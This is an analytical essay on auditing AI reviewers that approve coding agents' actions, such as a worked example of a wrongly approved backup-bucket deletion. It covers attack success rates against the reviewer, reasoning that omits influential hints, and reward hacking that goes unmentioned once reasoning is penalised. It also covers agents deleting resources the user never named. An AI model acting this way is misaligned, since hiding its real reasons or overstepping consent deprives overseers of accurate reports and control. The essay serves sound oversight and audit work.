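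The test doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden tool outputs, so it can't show that they caused the difference. Most of the gap existed before either reviewer made a decision. Without any reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hiding tool results from the classifier prevents it from determining where a name came from. In Anthropic's example, an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned. The agent may have found the job in a query or made up the identifier. In the bucket deletion, a reviewer without tool results would likewise have the user's request and the command naming "db-backups-old", but not the list from which the agent chose it.

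Some rules still work under these conditions. By default, the classifier blocks the deletion of a lasting resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. It can apply that rule just by comparing the command with the earlier messages and actions, but these don't show whether the bucket is in use.

Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps with selected facts. After Apollo Research's attacks, it strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and what state it is in. Deployers can do something similar with a hook, a script that Claude Code runs at a fixed point in a session. A hook can attach a note to a tool call's result, and the classifier receives the note but not the result. Facts that had fallen only under the third definition then also fall under the second.

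When a reviewer works from filtered input, the record has to include both what it received and what the software withheld, with a label on each item. Suppose the list of buckets showed that "db-backups-old" had received new data that morning, but the software withheld this from the reviewer. An investigator with the whole session but no labels would probably blame the reviewer for ignoring a date it never received. An investigator with only the filtered input would also blame the wrong component, because they would never learn that the acting agent had received the date.

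### Which definition suits which purpose

Only the second definition works for replay, which means running the same model on the same input again. The request alone isn't enough because it lacks the text that other software added. Adding facts that the reviewer never received also fails because it changes the question. Even an exact copy of the input may not produce an identical answer, mostly because of the model and its hardware rather than the record.

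The third definition is the one to use for judging whether an approval was right. A reviewer can decide sensibly based on its input and still approve something that should never have happened. The remedy then is to change what the reviewer receives, since a different model might do no better. If the input included the decisive fact and the reviewer approved anyway, the model or its instructions are at fault. Telling these cases apart requires both the rendered input and the outside facts.

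The third definition is difficult to use because it has no natural limit. After an accident, almost any fact can seem like one that someone should have considered, and no deployer can store the state of its whole business with every approval. The practical solution is for the deployer to list in advance the facts needed to apply each rule in its policy, much as Nian and colleagues list required fields. Applying a rule against deleting buckets that the user hasn't named requires the user's words and the bucket's name. Applying a rule against deleting live backups also requires the date of the last write and the databases that depend on the bucket.

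The deployer has to capture such facts before the action runs, because a deletion can destroy the evidence along with the data. Any list made in advance will omit some important facts, and for those an investigator depends on records that other systems happened to keep.

The first definition has a narrower use. Comparing the caller's request with the rendered input shows which text the deployer sent and which came from elsewhere, which helps when a deployer and a provider disagree about whose instruction led to an approval.

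### Rebuilding the input at 14:03:07

The table below reconstructs the input for the bucket deletion, assuming a reviewer built like auto mode's classifier. The case-specific contents are invented. The last column shows what the log would contain if the deployer had saved only the prompt template, the fixed text with empty slots for everything that varies.

| Part | What the reviewer received | What a template-only log keeps |
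|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | How to judge an action and the user's consent | The same text |
| Rules | The built-in rules of that release, plus storage policy 3: delete only buckets the user has named | The placeholder "$defaults" and an empty slot |
| Project instructions | "Nightly database backups go to cloud storage" | Nothing |
| User's message | "Clean up the old backups" | An empty slot |
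| Earlier actions | The command that listed the buckets, without its output | Nothing |
| Proposed action | Delete bucket "db-backups-old" | An empty slot |
| Final instruction | Answer yes or no, and block if in doubt | The same text |
| Settings | A limit of one token for the answer | Nothing |

The software withheld two further items. One was the output of the listing command, which named six buckets and showed that "db-backups-old" had last received data at 02:00 that day. The other was the agent's comment that the bucket's name suggested an old backup.

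With only the template, the engineer would have the same text for this approval as for every other approval that afternoon. The engineer could tell that the reviewer had instructions for judging deletions, but not which bucket the agent proposed to delete, what the user had asked for, or whether the reviewer had received the storage policy.

The engineer can answer all three questions from the rendered input. It shows that the reviewer had received the storage policy and so had everything it needed to block the deletion. The withheld list shows that the acting agent had evidence that the bucket was in use and proposed to delete it anyway. The engineer now has two problems to fix. The reviewer failed to apply a rule it had received, and the date was missing, which a hook could supply the next time an agent proposes to delete a bucket.

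## Which model decided, and whether the decision can be run again

The engineer can run the same model on the stored input again to see whether it still approves the deletion. If it does, the reviewer probably has a lasting weakness, but if it usually doesn't, the approval was partly bad luck. This test only works if the record identifies the model, and most records identify it by a name.

### What a model name fixes

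A model snapshot is one fixed set of weights, the numbers a model learned in training. It runs inside a serving system, which includes the hardware and software, the numerical precision of the stored weights, request routing, safety filters, and the reviewer's instructions and policy. A change to any of these can change a verdict. The table shows how much of this each kind of identifier specifies.

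| Recorded identity | Example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Product name | Auto-review | The model, its instructions and everything else |
| Alias | gpt-5.6 | The snapshot behind the alias |
| Dated identifier | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | The serving system, and the weights if the provider breaks its word |
| Hash of the weights | 7be0… (invented) | The serving system |
| Hash of the weights plus a full description of the serving system | The same hash with software version, precision, filters and policy version | Other users' traffic on the same server |

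An alias lets a provider replace a model without asking every customer to edit their software. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that requests for gpt-5.6 go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the reviewer in Codex also uses an alias. Codex requested gpt-5.4 by name until 16 April 2026, when OpenAI switched it to "codex-auto-review", a name that OpenAI's servers match to a model. OpenAI can now change the reviewer, or try two versions on different users, without updating users' software. Two approvals a minute apart could therefore come from different models but appear under the same model name in the log.

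Claude Code's request events contain the model name (a string such as "claude-sonnet-5"), the effort level and a request ID. Anthropic does not list a hash of the model's weights among the fields. The request ID may be the most useful field in a dispute, because the provider can look it up in its own logs for as long as it keeps them. When the permission check runs on Anthropic's server as part of the agent's own request, the event may name the acting agent's model instead of the reviewer's.

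The policy needs a version too. OpenAI explains that in Codex, an organisation can replace part of the reviewer's policy, and a user can set a local one if the organisation hasn't. Zhao similarly argues that the records of each run must identify the model, the tool definitions and every control, including the approval gate, to support the claim that a deployed agent is the one its documentation describes.

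### The same name before and after an update

In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable, though its name had not changed. OpenAI traced the behavior to a training update that gave too much weight to short-term user approval, and reversed the update within four days, again without changing the name.

Suppose the AI reviewer had run on GPT-4o and approved the bucket deletion during those four days. A more agreeable model might well read "clean up the old backups" as consent to delete whatever the agent picked. Three months later, the engineer sends the stored input to "GPT-4o" and gets a block every time. The engineer would probably conclude that the approval was a fluke, even though it came from different weights and that model might have approved every similar request that week.

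An announced update is easier to account for. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 without renaming it, but the announcement gave a date, so an investigator with a reliable timestamp can at least tell whether an approval came before or after the update.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tested whether metadata from the provider can identify the configuration that served a request. OpenAI's older interface returns a "system fingerprint" with each response, which is supposed to do this. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 69,600 times, divided equally among six model names. Requests to each name returned between 37 and 223 different fingerprints. Even for the most stable name, a dated GPT-4o identifier, the most common fingerprint appeared in only 18.8% of responses.

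The paper concludes that none of these names, even the dated ones, is a stable reference. That is true of the serving system as a whole, but the data don't show that the weights behind the dated names changed, because new hardware or software can also produce a new fingerprint. The fingerprints did carry some information about the model. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 identifier and none with the other two dated versions, as expected if the alias pointed to the August snapshot. However, OpenAI has marked the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer interface doesn't return it.

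### Fallback models and hidden changes

A request can also reach a model the deployer didn't ask for. Several Claude models have safety filters that may decline a request, and a deployer can choose to have Anthropic's server retry declined requests on another model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that harmless security work can trigger these filters, so a reviewer that judges commands from a security test could plausibly trigger them too.

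The response includes the name of the model that answered, but a logger that reads only the opening event of a streamed answer can record the wrong one. If the first model declines partway through, the opening event has already named that model, and the replacement's name arrives later. For about an hour after a fallback, the server can also send later turns of the conversation straight to the replacement. Those turns lack the usual handoff marker, but their model field is still correct. A record should therefore store both the model requested and the model that answered. This is practical, since Inspect, an open-source evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, already records which model served each generation, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

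A provider can also alter a model's behaviour without switching to another model. In June 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quoted Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic planned to make the model less effective on requests about building frontier language models, without notifying the user. It could change the prompt, adjust the model's internal activity as it ran, or add a small trained component to the weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible. The plan did not concern approvals, but it shows that a log can record the correct model name even when the provider has altered the model.

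### Why the same input can give different answers

A replay can give a different result even with an unchanged snapshot and an exact copy of the input. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. On most commercial services, identical inputs can give different outputs even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token.

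Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces differing outputs for the same input to rounding. Computers store the numbers in a model's calculations with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

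The same request can produce different outputs because a server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a batch affects how the chip splits up its sums. This changes the rounding, which shifts the probabilities very slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one comes first, and everything the model writes afterwards can differ. Many engineers had blamed the parallel parts of the chip for finishing in an unpredictable order, but the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

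The company asked an open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". The company then replaced the server's arithmetic routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When it repeated the test, all 1,000 texts were identical.

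The fix slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model on one chip, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first deterministic version and 42 seconds with an improved one. The company released its routines with a demonstration for vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. vLLM and its rival SGLang have since added optional deterministic modes. These help a deployer that hosts its own reviewer, but a customer of a commercial service must accept the provider's arithmetic.

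An approval is easier to reproduce when the model's answer is short. A one-token verdict can change only at that token, and at temperature zero it does so only if "allow" and "block" are nearly tied. A reviewer that writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before its verdict can diverge at any of them, and an early difference can lead to a different conclusion. In Claude Code's two-stage classifier, an approval from the first stage should therefore be easier to reproduce than one from the second.

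### Exact and statistical replay

An exact replay reproduces the original computation down to the last digit. It requires the same model snapshot, rendered input, settings, software and type of chip, as well as the random seed if the model picks tokens at random. The arithmetic must also not depend on how requests are batched. The original decision must have run on a deterministic server too, or the replay may consistently give a different answer from the original. If all these conditions are met, one replay is enough, and a mismatch means that something in the record is wrong or missing.

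A statistical replay runs the input many times and estimates how often the reviewer approves. It is the only kind available to most customers, and it shows less than people may expect. Suppose the engineer runs the bucket deletion twenty times and gets twenty approvals. If the reviewer approves with probability p, the chance of that result is p²⁰. To find the lowest value of p that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence, set

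p²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.86.

Twenty approvals in twenty replays therefore show only that the approval probability exceeds about 0.86. A reviewer that blocked this deletion one time in eight would still approve it twenty times in a row about 7% of the time. To show that the probability exceeds 0.99, the engineer needs 299 approvals in a row. If two of the twenty replays end in a block, the replays show only that the probability exceeds about 0.72.

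The calculation assumes that the replays are independent, which is doubtful at temperature zero. Twenty replays on a quiet server at night may all run in batches of the same size and repeat the same rounding, and so provide little more information than one. Spreading them over several days and different levels of traffic helps. Even then, the estimate describes the current serving system, which may differ from the one that made the decision.

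### Why the verdict's probability is worth logging

When a reviewer model answers in one token, it first assigns a probability to "allow" and to "block". These are the probabilities an engineer tries to estimate by replaying the decision. If the software saves both, one record can be more informative than hundreds of replays.

Suppose the log for 14:03:07 gives "allow" a probability of 0.53. That is close to an even split, and slightly different wording or a different batch might have produced a block. The deployer could send such close calls to a person. If the probability was 0.998, the reviewer strongly favored the wrong verdict, and similar requests will probably get through until someone changes its instructions or the model. At temperature zero, both cases leave the same verdict in the log, and twenty replays of either could easily return twenty approvals.

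The probability describes how strongly the model favoured one answer, not the chance that the action was safe, and a model can strongly favour a wrong answer. The probability is also less informative when the reviewer writes out its reasoning first, because that reasoning may have largely determined the verdict. Even if the verdict then has a probability of 0.99, another run might reason differently and block the action. For such reviewers, only repeated runs can measure how stable the decision is.

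Many commercial services return only text, so a deployer may be unable to get the probabilities. The tool-decision event that Claude Code exports has no field for them. A deployer that hosts its own reviewer can easily store them, along with the cut-off if the software blocks at a value other than one half.

### Checking which model served a request

Everything so far relies on the provider to report truthfully which model ran. Providers usually do, but they have a financial incentive to serve a cheaper model, particularly if they are resellers or host other developers' models. Bruckner cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models gave answers that didn't match those from the developer's own weights. A deployer has four ways to check which model ran.

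A provider can sign each response together with the model's name. The signature shows that the provider made that statement, but the name could still be false. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes that the user sign a receipt before an agent acts. The receipt can include a hash of the model's state, and verification fails if the hash no longer matches when the agent runs. A customer who can't inspect the server still depends on someone else to measure the model honestly. The proposal is an individual draft that expires on 15 December 2026.

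**Hardware attestation.** Some processors have a sealed area that even the machine's operator can't change without detection. When the server starts, the hardware measures the weights and software loaded in that area and certifies a signing key for that configuration. A deployer can store a signature made with that key alongside an approval and check it years later. The deployer also needs a trustworthy published list that shows which model each measurement corresponds to. Ristea and Mavroudis consider cost the main obstacle, because large-scale use requires suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that AI services don't yet have. Attestation also fails if the provider controls the whole system, and customers can't use it without the provider's cooperation.

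Statistical tests of outputs can check which model is running without the cooperation of the endpoint's operator. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages. The answers aren't truly random, and their pattern differs from model to model. The test compares an endpoint's answers with those of a trusted copy to check whether both run the same model. The survey cost $34.44, or about 21 cents per model. With about 120 questions, the test wrongly rejected 10.6% of genuine models and accepted the same share of impostors. Using the full set of questions reduced both error rates to 7.3%.

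Those error rates are too high to justify an accusation. If one endpoint in twenty were running the wrong model, the short test would flag about 145 endpoints in every 1,000, and only about 45 of those would be running the wrong model. The test would also be worse at detecting a slightly altered version of the right model than the unrelated models that made up most of the substitutes in the evaluation. A deployer could use it to decide which endpoints to examine more closely.

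The test compares the endpoint with a trusted copy of the model, and for a closed model that copy usually comes from the provider itself. The test also examines the endpoint only on the day it is run, so it can't establish which model approved a deletion three months earlier. A deployer would have to run it regularly and keep the results.

**Cryptographic proofs of inference.** A provider can prove mathematically that a particular set of weights generated a particular output, without revealing the weights. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) puts the overhead at 1,000 to 10,000 times the original computation, so an approval that took half a second of computing would need between eight minutes and well over an hour. The paper proposes a method that requires far less computation but gives an auditor statistical evidence instead of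 a proof. The provider commits to a compressed trace of the model's internal activity before it knows which parts the auditor will check. This adds 224 bytes per request and, when the server handles 32 requests at a time, at most 2.1% to the computation.

For most deployers in 2026, the realistic choice is to store the provider's identifiers and test the endpoint from time to time. A deployer that needs certainty can run an open-weight reviewer on its own machines and record the hash of the weights. An outsider would still have to trust that deployer or ask for hardware attestation.

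### When the snapshot is no longer available

Providers retire models, often within a year or two. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates. On 2 June 2026, for example, OpenAI gave developers six months' notice that it would remove three image models. *Clarification needed*, a developer's question on OpenAI's forum, quotes a notice that API access to four dated GPT-5 snapshots, the oldest from August 2025, will end on 10 December 2026. The developer asked whether the undated alias gpt-5-mini would keep working. If an alias keeps working after its snapshot is removed, a replay that uses the alias will run on a different model without an error message.

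A provider can keep a model's weights after customers lose access to the model. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment doesn't include customer access to retired models, and the weights don't include the serving software, filters and hidden instructions used at the time. A customer who asked the provider to rerun an old decision would also be relying on the company whose model was under investigation. A deployer that expects disputes could ask for its contract to include replay access to a named snapshot for a fixed period.

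Once the snapshot is no longer available to run, the engineer can't determine how likely it was to approve the bucket deletion unless someone logged that probability at the time. The engineer can give the stored input to the successor model, but the result only shows how the successor behaves. If the successor blocks the deletion, the provider may have fixed the weakness, or the old model may also have blocked it most of the time. If the successor approves it, the problem exists today, but the old model may have approved for a different reason. Nobody can change one sentence of the input to test whether the old model would have decided differently.

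## The stated rationale: reasons, causes and explanations after the fact

The rationale is the reason the AI reviewer states for its decision. Once the model snapshot is gone and nobody can replay the decision, the rationale may be the only direct evidence of why the reviewer approved the bucket deletion. Its value as evidence depends on what kind of text it is and when the model wrote it.

### Four kinds of rationale

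Some reviewers write out their reasoning before they decide, as the second stage of Claude Code's classifier does. Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, so the reasoning can influence the verdict.

A short justification usually cites a rule and a fact, for example "Allowed under storage policy 3: the user named this bucket". A justification written after the verdict can't have caused it, so the record should show which of the two the model wrote first.

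When someone later asks the reviewer why it approved something, the model that answers can read whatever text the questioner supplies, but it no longer has the original computation and may be a different snapshot. Neely (2026), in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record*, argues that an explanation given on request is worth very little in a dispute, where people first ask who authorised the action and within what limits. Courts are similarly wary of reasons that an authority invents after its decision.

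An ordinary program produces the result of a machine-checked rule. Neely describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could issue refunds under $25. An $18 refund went through, but a check outside the model blocked one of $40. A log entry such as "amount 40, limit 25, blocked" fully explains that outcome, because the comparison produced it. This only works for rules that a program can evaluate. A program can check whether the user's message contains "db-backups-old", but not whether the user meant "the old backups" to include that bucket.

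### Justifying reasons and causes

A justifying reason is a fact that would make the decision right under the policy. A cause is whatever led the reviewer to its decision. Suppose the reviewer approved the deletion because the word "old" appeared in both the request and the bucket's name, and then wrote that the user had identified the bucket by name. The matching word caused the approval, and the statement about the user is an attempt to justify it.

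Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. Faithfulness is separate from whether the decision was good or whether the policy allowed it.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers usually can't observe what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

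In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether a model's stated reasoning mentions a hint that changed its answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in 25% of such cases and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, the hints appeared in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

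*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 41,832 runs, the hint changed the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

Models acknowledged 79.4% of the influential hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. An AI reviewer faces a similar influence when its input includes an earlier approval of a similar action.

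These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the difference. Grading the same 10,276 cases a second way gave an overall figure of 82.6%, up from 69.7%. None of these figures can be used as an estimate for a particular AI reviewer, but in every version of the test, a substantial share of the reasoning omitted a factor that had changed the answer.

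*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might follow the hint and still report its other steps accurately. This is a fair objection to calling the whole text a fabrication, but an investigator would still lack the fact that decided the case.

Reasoning written before the verdict is also weaker evidence than its position suggests. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted this as well as a language model that read the finished reasoning. Some of the decision may therefore already exist when the model starts to write.

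*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to AI review. Six models picked the better of two texts and gave a short reason. The researchers added invented labels to the texts and then swapped them. In one test, on factual explanations, one text was labelled 2025 and the other 1950. GPT-4o chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when it had the 2025 label than when it had the 1950 label, and its reasons never mentioned the dates. Qwen3-235B mentioned them in 57% of its reasons, but its choices still shifted by 32 points.

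The judges were older models, and each test used only 100 pairs of texts, so current reviewers may do better. Still, adding a "reason" field to the output doesn't by itself make a reviewer report its real reasons.

### What stated reasons can predict

A rationale may leave something out and still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its behaviour in similar cases. The observer, a second model, received a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different version of the question. It predicted the first model's answer to the new version, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

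(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20 = 0.3, which means that the explanation removed 30% of the observer's errors.

Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. A model's own explanations helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. A model's explanations therefore seem to draw on some information about its own decisions that outsiders lack.

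However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five observer models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

Stored rationales are more useful in bulk than one at a time. A deployer can search thousands of them for recurring mistakes about consent, but can't establish from a single rationale what caused a particular approval.

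### When training penalises visible shortcuts

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly.

In the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the increase. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon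 responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the penalised run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

One small run can't show how large the effect would be in an AI reviewer. But a deployer that fine-tunes its reviewer to write reasons its auditors like would be applying similar pressure. It would be safer to grade only the verdicts during training.

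### Approvals without reasons

Most approvals in Claude Code's auto mode have no stated rationale. At Anthropic's March error rates, the one-token first stage would allow about 9,150 of 10,000 harmless calls without reasoning. The second stage, which reasons in writing before deciding, would allow another 810 and block the remaining 40. About 92% of the approvals would therefore have no stated reason, while every block would have one.

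The proportions differ for dangerous actions. By the same figures, roughly four in ten of the wrongly approved overeager actions passed at the first stage, without reasoning, though this share is very uncertain because the sample is small. For the other six in ten, an investigator who can read the second stage's reasoning could check whether the classifier overlooked the danger or misread the user's consent.

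If the engineer later asks a model to explain a one-token approval, the answer should go in a separate field with its own date and model identifier, and the "none produced" entry should stay. Otherwise a later reader could mistake the explanation for something the reviewer wrote at the time.

Reviewers write their reasons for blocking an action mainly for the acting agent. Trębacz and colleagues write that a denial in Codex includes a rationale so that the agent can continue safely. Such a rationale may describe what the agent should do next without citing the rule the reviewer applied.

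### Reasoning that the log withholds

Many models write extended thinking, a working text that comes before the visible answer, but the deployer can't always read it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's response event leaves this thinking out. Deployers can also export full request and response bodies in the log stream, but Claude Code redacts the thinking there too. However, the reason for a block is returned to the acting agent as a tool result, so a deployer that keeps the session transcript can recover that reason.

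The model's thinking may be the most informative text missing from the log. In a rough keyword count, Young found that models mentioned the planted hint in about 87.5% of their thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A short answer naturally omits most of what came before it, though Young describes the gap as suppression. Either way, a deployer that keeps only the answer will often lose the mention of what influenced it.

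A record should therefore distinguish "withheld by provider" from "none produced", because an investigator can ask the provider for the text only if it exists.

### Is an unfaithful rationale worthless?

The case against storing rationales has four premises:

1. A record includes a rationale so that an investigator can learn why the reviewer decided as it did.
2. A rationale can only serve that purpose if it reports the cause of the decision.
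3. Models often leave out the cause.
4. The text alone doesn't reveal whether the cause is missing.

If all four are true, a stored rationale can't explain an approval, and it may mislead an investigator who trusts it.

The planted-hint experiments support the third premise, although the rate varies widely between models. The fourth is right about single rationales, since fluent and detailed reasoning can still omit the cause. The second is too strict, because the explanations Mayne and colleagues tested improved predictions despite being imperfect. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) similarly notes that reasoning can be useful evidence for a monitor even if it doesn't faithfully explain the answer. It also cites a finding that models have more trouble evading a monitor when the task requires them to reason in writing. This finding is of little help with approvals, because an AI reviewer can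 approve a deletion in one token.

A rationale also has a use that the first premise leaves out: it commits the reviewer to claims that someone can check. Whether "The user named this bucket" is true doesn't depend on what caused the approval. When the engineer opens the stored input and finds only "clean up the old backups", she knows that the claim is false and that the approval broke storage policy 3. If the user had named the bucket, the approval would have complied with the policy, even if the matching word "old" had actually swayed the model.

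This reply works only if the claims are specific. A rationale such as "The action appears consistent with the user's intent" commits the reviewer to almost nothing. Hospitals have a similar problem with the reasons doctors enter when they override a drug warning. A deployer can make vague answers easy to detect by requiring the reviewer to state the facts the policy depends on.

Checking claims one at a time can also miss a pattern. The judges in the labelling experiment could have given a defensible reason for every choice while basing many of them on the dates. Similarly, a reviewer might approve deletions more readily for one team than for another, even though each record looks fine on its own. The cause also matters when fixing a mistake. If the engineer rewrites the instructions on consent but the model was reacting to the word "old", it may well approve another deletion by mistake.

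### Changing one input

To look for the cause, an engineer can change one fact in the stored input, run both versions, and compare the verdicts and the reasons. This requires the original snapshot. The possible results are:

| Verdict | Stated reason | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes to match | The fact influenced the verdict, and the rationale reports it |
| Changes | Never mentions the fact | The rationale leaves out an influence |
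| Stays the same | Changes to match | The model adapts its reason to the input, but this fact alone didn't decide the verdict |
| Stays the same | Still cites the fact after its removal | The rationale contains a false claim |

Suppose a reviewer approves the bucket deletion in 18 of 20 runs and each time cites only the user's request. The engineer then renames the bucket "db-backups-main" throughout the input, and approvals fall to 7 of 20. The name almost certainly influenced the verdict but was missing from the rationale. A fall from 18 to 15 could easily be due to chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against relying on single runs, because explanations, like verdicts, can vary between runs.

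A fact may have contributed to a verdict even if changing that fact alone leaves the verdict the same. The bucket's name and the user's request might each have been enough for approval. If so, the engineer would have to change both to see an effect. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for changing only one concept at a time, and for inserting random words that produce unrealistic cases. They compared real cases that differed in at most two features. A deployer could do the same with its own log, for example by comparing deletion requests that differ only in the bucket's name and the user's wording.

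The engineer can also ask the reviewer which small change would have reversed its verdict, and then make that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) evaluates models' answers by whether the edit reverses the verdict, how small the edit is, and how well it matches the evidence people had marked as relevant. Suppose the reviewer says it would have blocked the deletion if the bucket's name had contained "live". If it still approves deleting "db-backups-live", it was wrong about its own behaviour. An explanation requested months later can be useful in this form because it makes a prediction the engineer can test.

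### What to log

When a reviewer gives reasons, the minimum record should have several rationale fields instead of one. The values below are invented, on the assumption that the reviewer wrote a justification for the bucket deletion.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Kind of rationale | Short justification, written after the verdict |
| Rule cited | Storage policy 3: delete only buckets the user has named |
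| Fact relied on | "The user named this bucket" |
| Pointer to the input | User's message 1, with its hash |
| Automatic check | "db-backups-old" not found in message 1 |
| Margin | "Allow" at 0.53, with a cut-off of 0.50 |
| Fuller reasoning | Withheld by provider |

The pointer identifies the exact part of the input that is supposed to support the claim. An investigator can check that part without rereading the whole session, and a program can often check it before the action runs. In the example, the program searches the user's message for the bucket's name, doesn't find it, and sends the decision to a person. This check would interrupt some legitimate requests, such as "delete the second one on the list", where the user identifies a bucket without typing its name.

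The margin is the distance between the probability of "allow" and the cut-off. Storing it next to a false claim helps an investigator tell a close call from a mistake that the reviewer is likely to repeat. If the reviewer gives its verdict before its reason, recording the margin also means that tests with altered inputs need fewer runs, because one run of each version can reveal a shift in probability even when the verdict stays the same.

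Citing a rule and pointing to a fact might take a few dozen tokens instead of the one-token filter's single token, which makes every approval slower and more expensive. A deployer can limit the requirement to irreversible actions, such as deleting a bucket or sending a payment.

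## Legal duties to give reasons for automated decisions

Courts and legislatures worked out what counts as an adequate reason long before AI reviewers existed. Their rules differ in who may ask for reasons and how much detail is enough, and most apply only when someone has been refused something. Usually none of them cover an AI reviewer's approval of a bucket deletion. But a deployer designing a rationale field faces many of the same questions, and judges have tested some of the answers on hard cases.

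### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

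Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) largely shape how these articles are now interpreted. The first is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculated a woman's score, and a lender then refused her loan application. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

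TLT's *Schufa case*, a law firm's summary, gives two reasons for this. First, a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Second, if only the bank counted as the decision-maker, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

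SCHUFA's reasoning implies that an AI system that only recommends can be the real decision-maker if the people who receive its recommendations nearly always follow them. A record that names a human approver therefore doesn't settle who decided. An investigator would also want to know what the AI system recommended and how often people disagreed with it.

### Explaining what was actually applied

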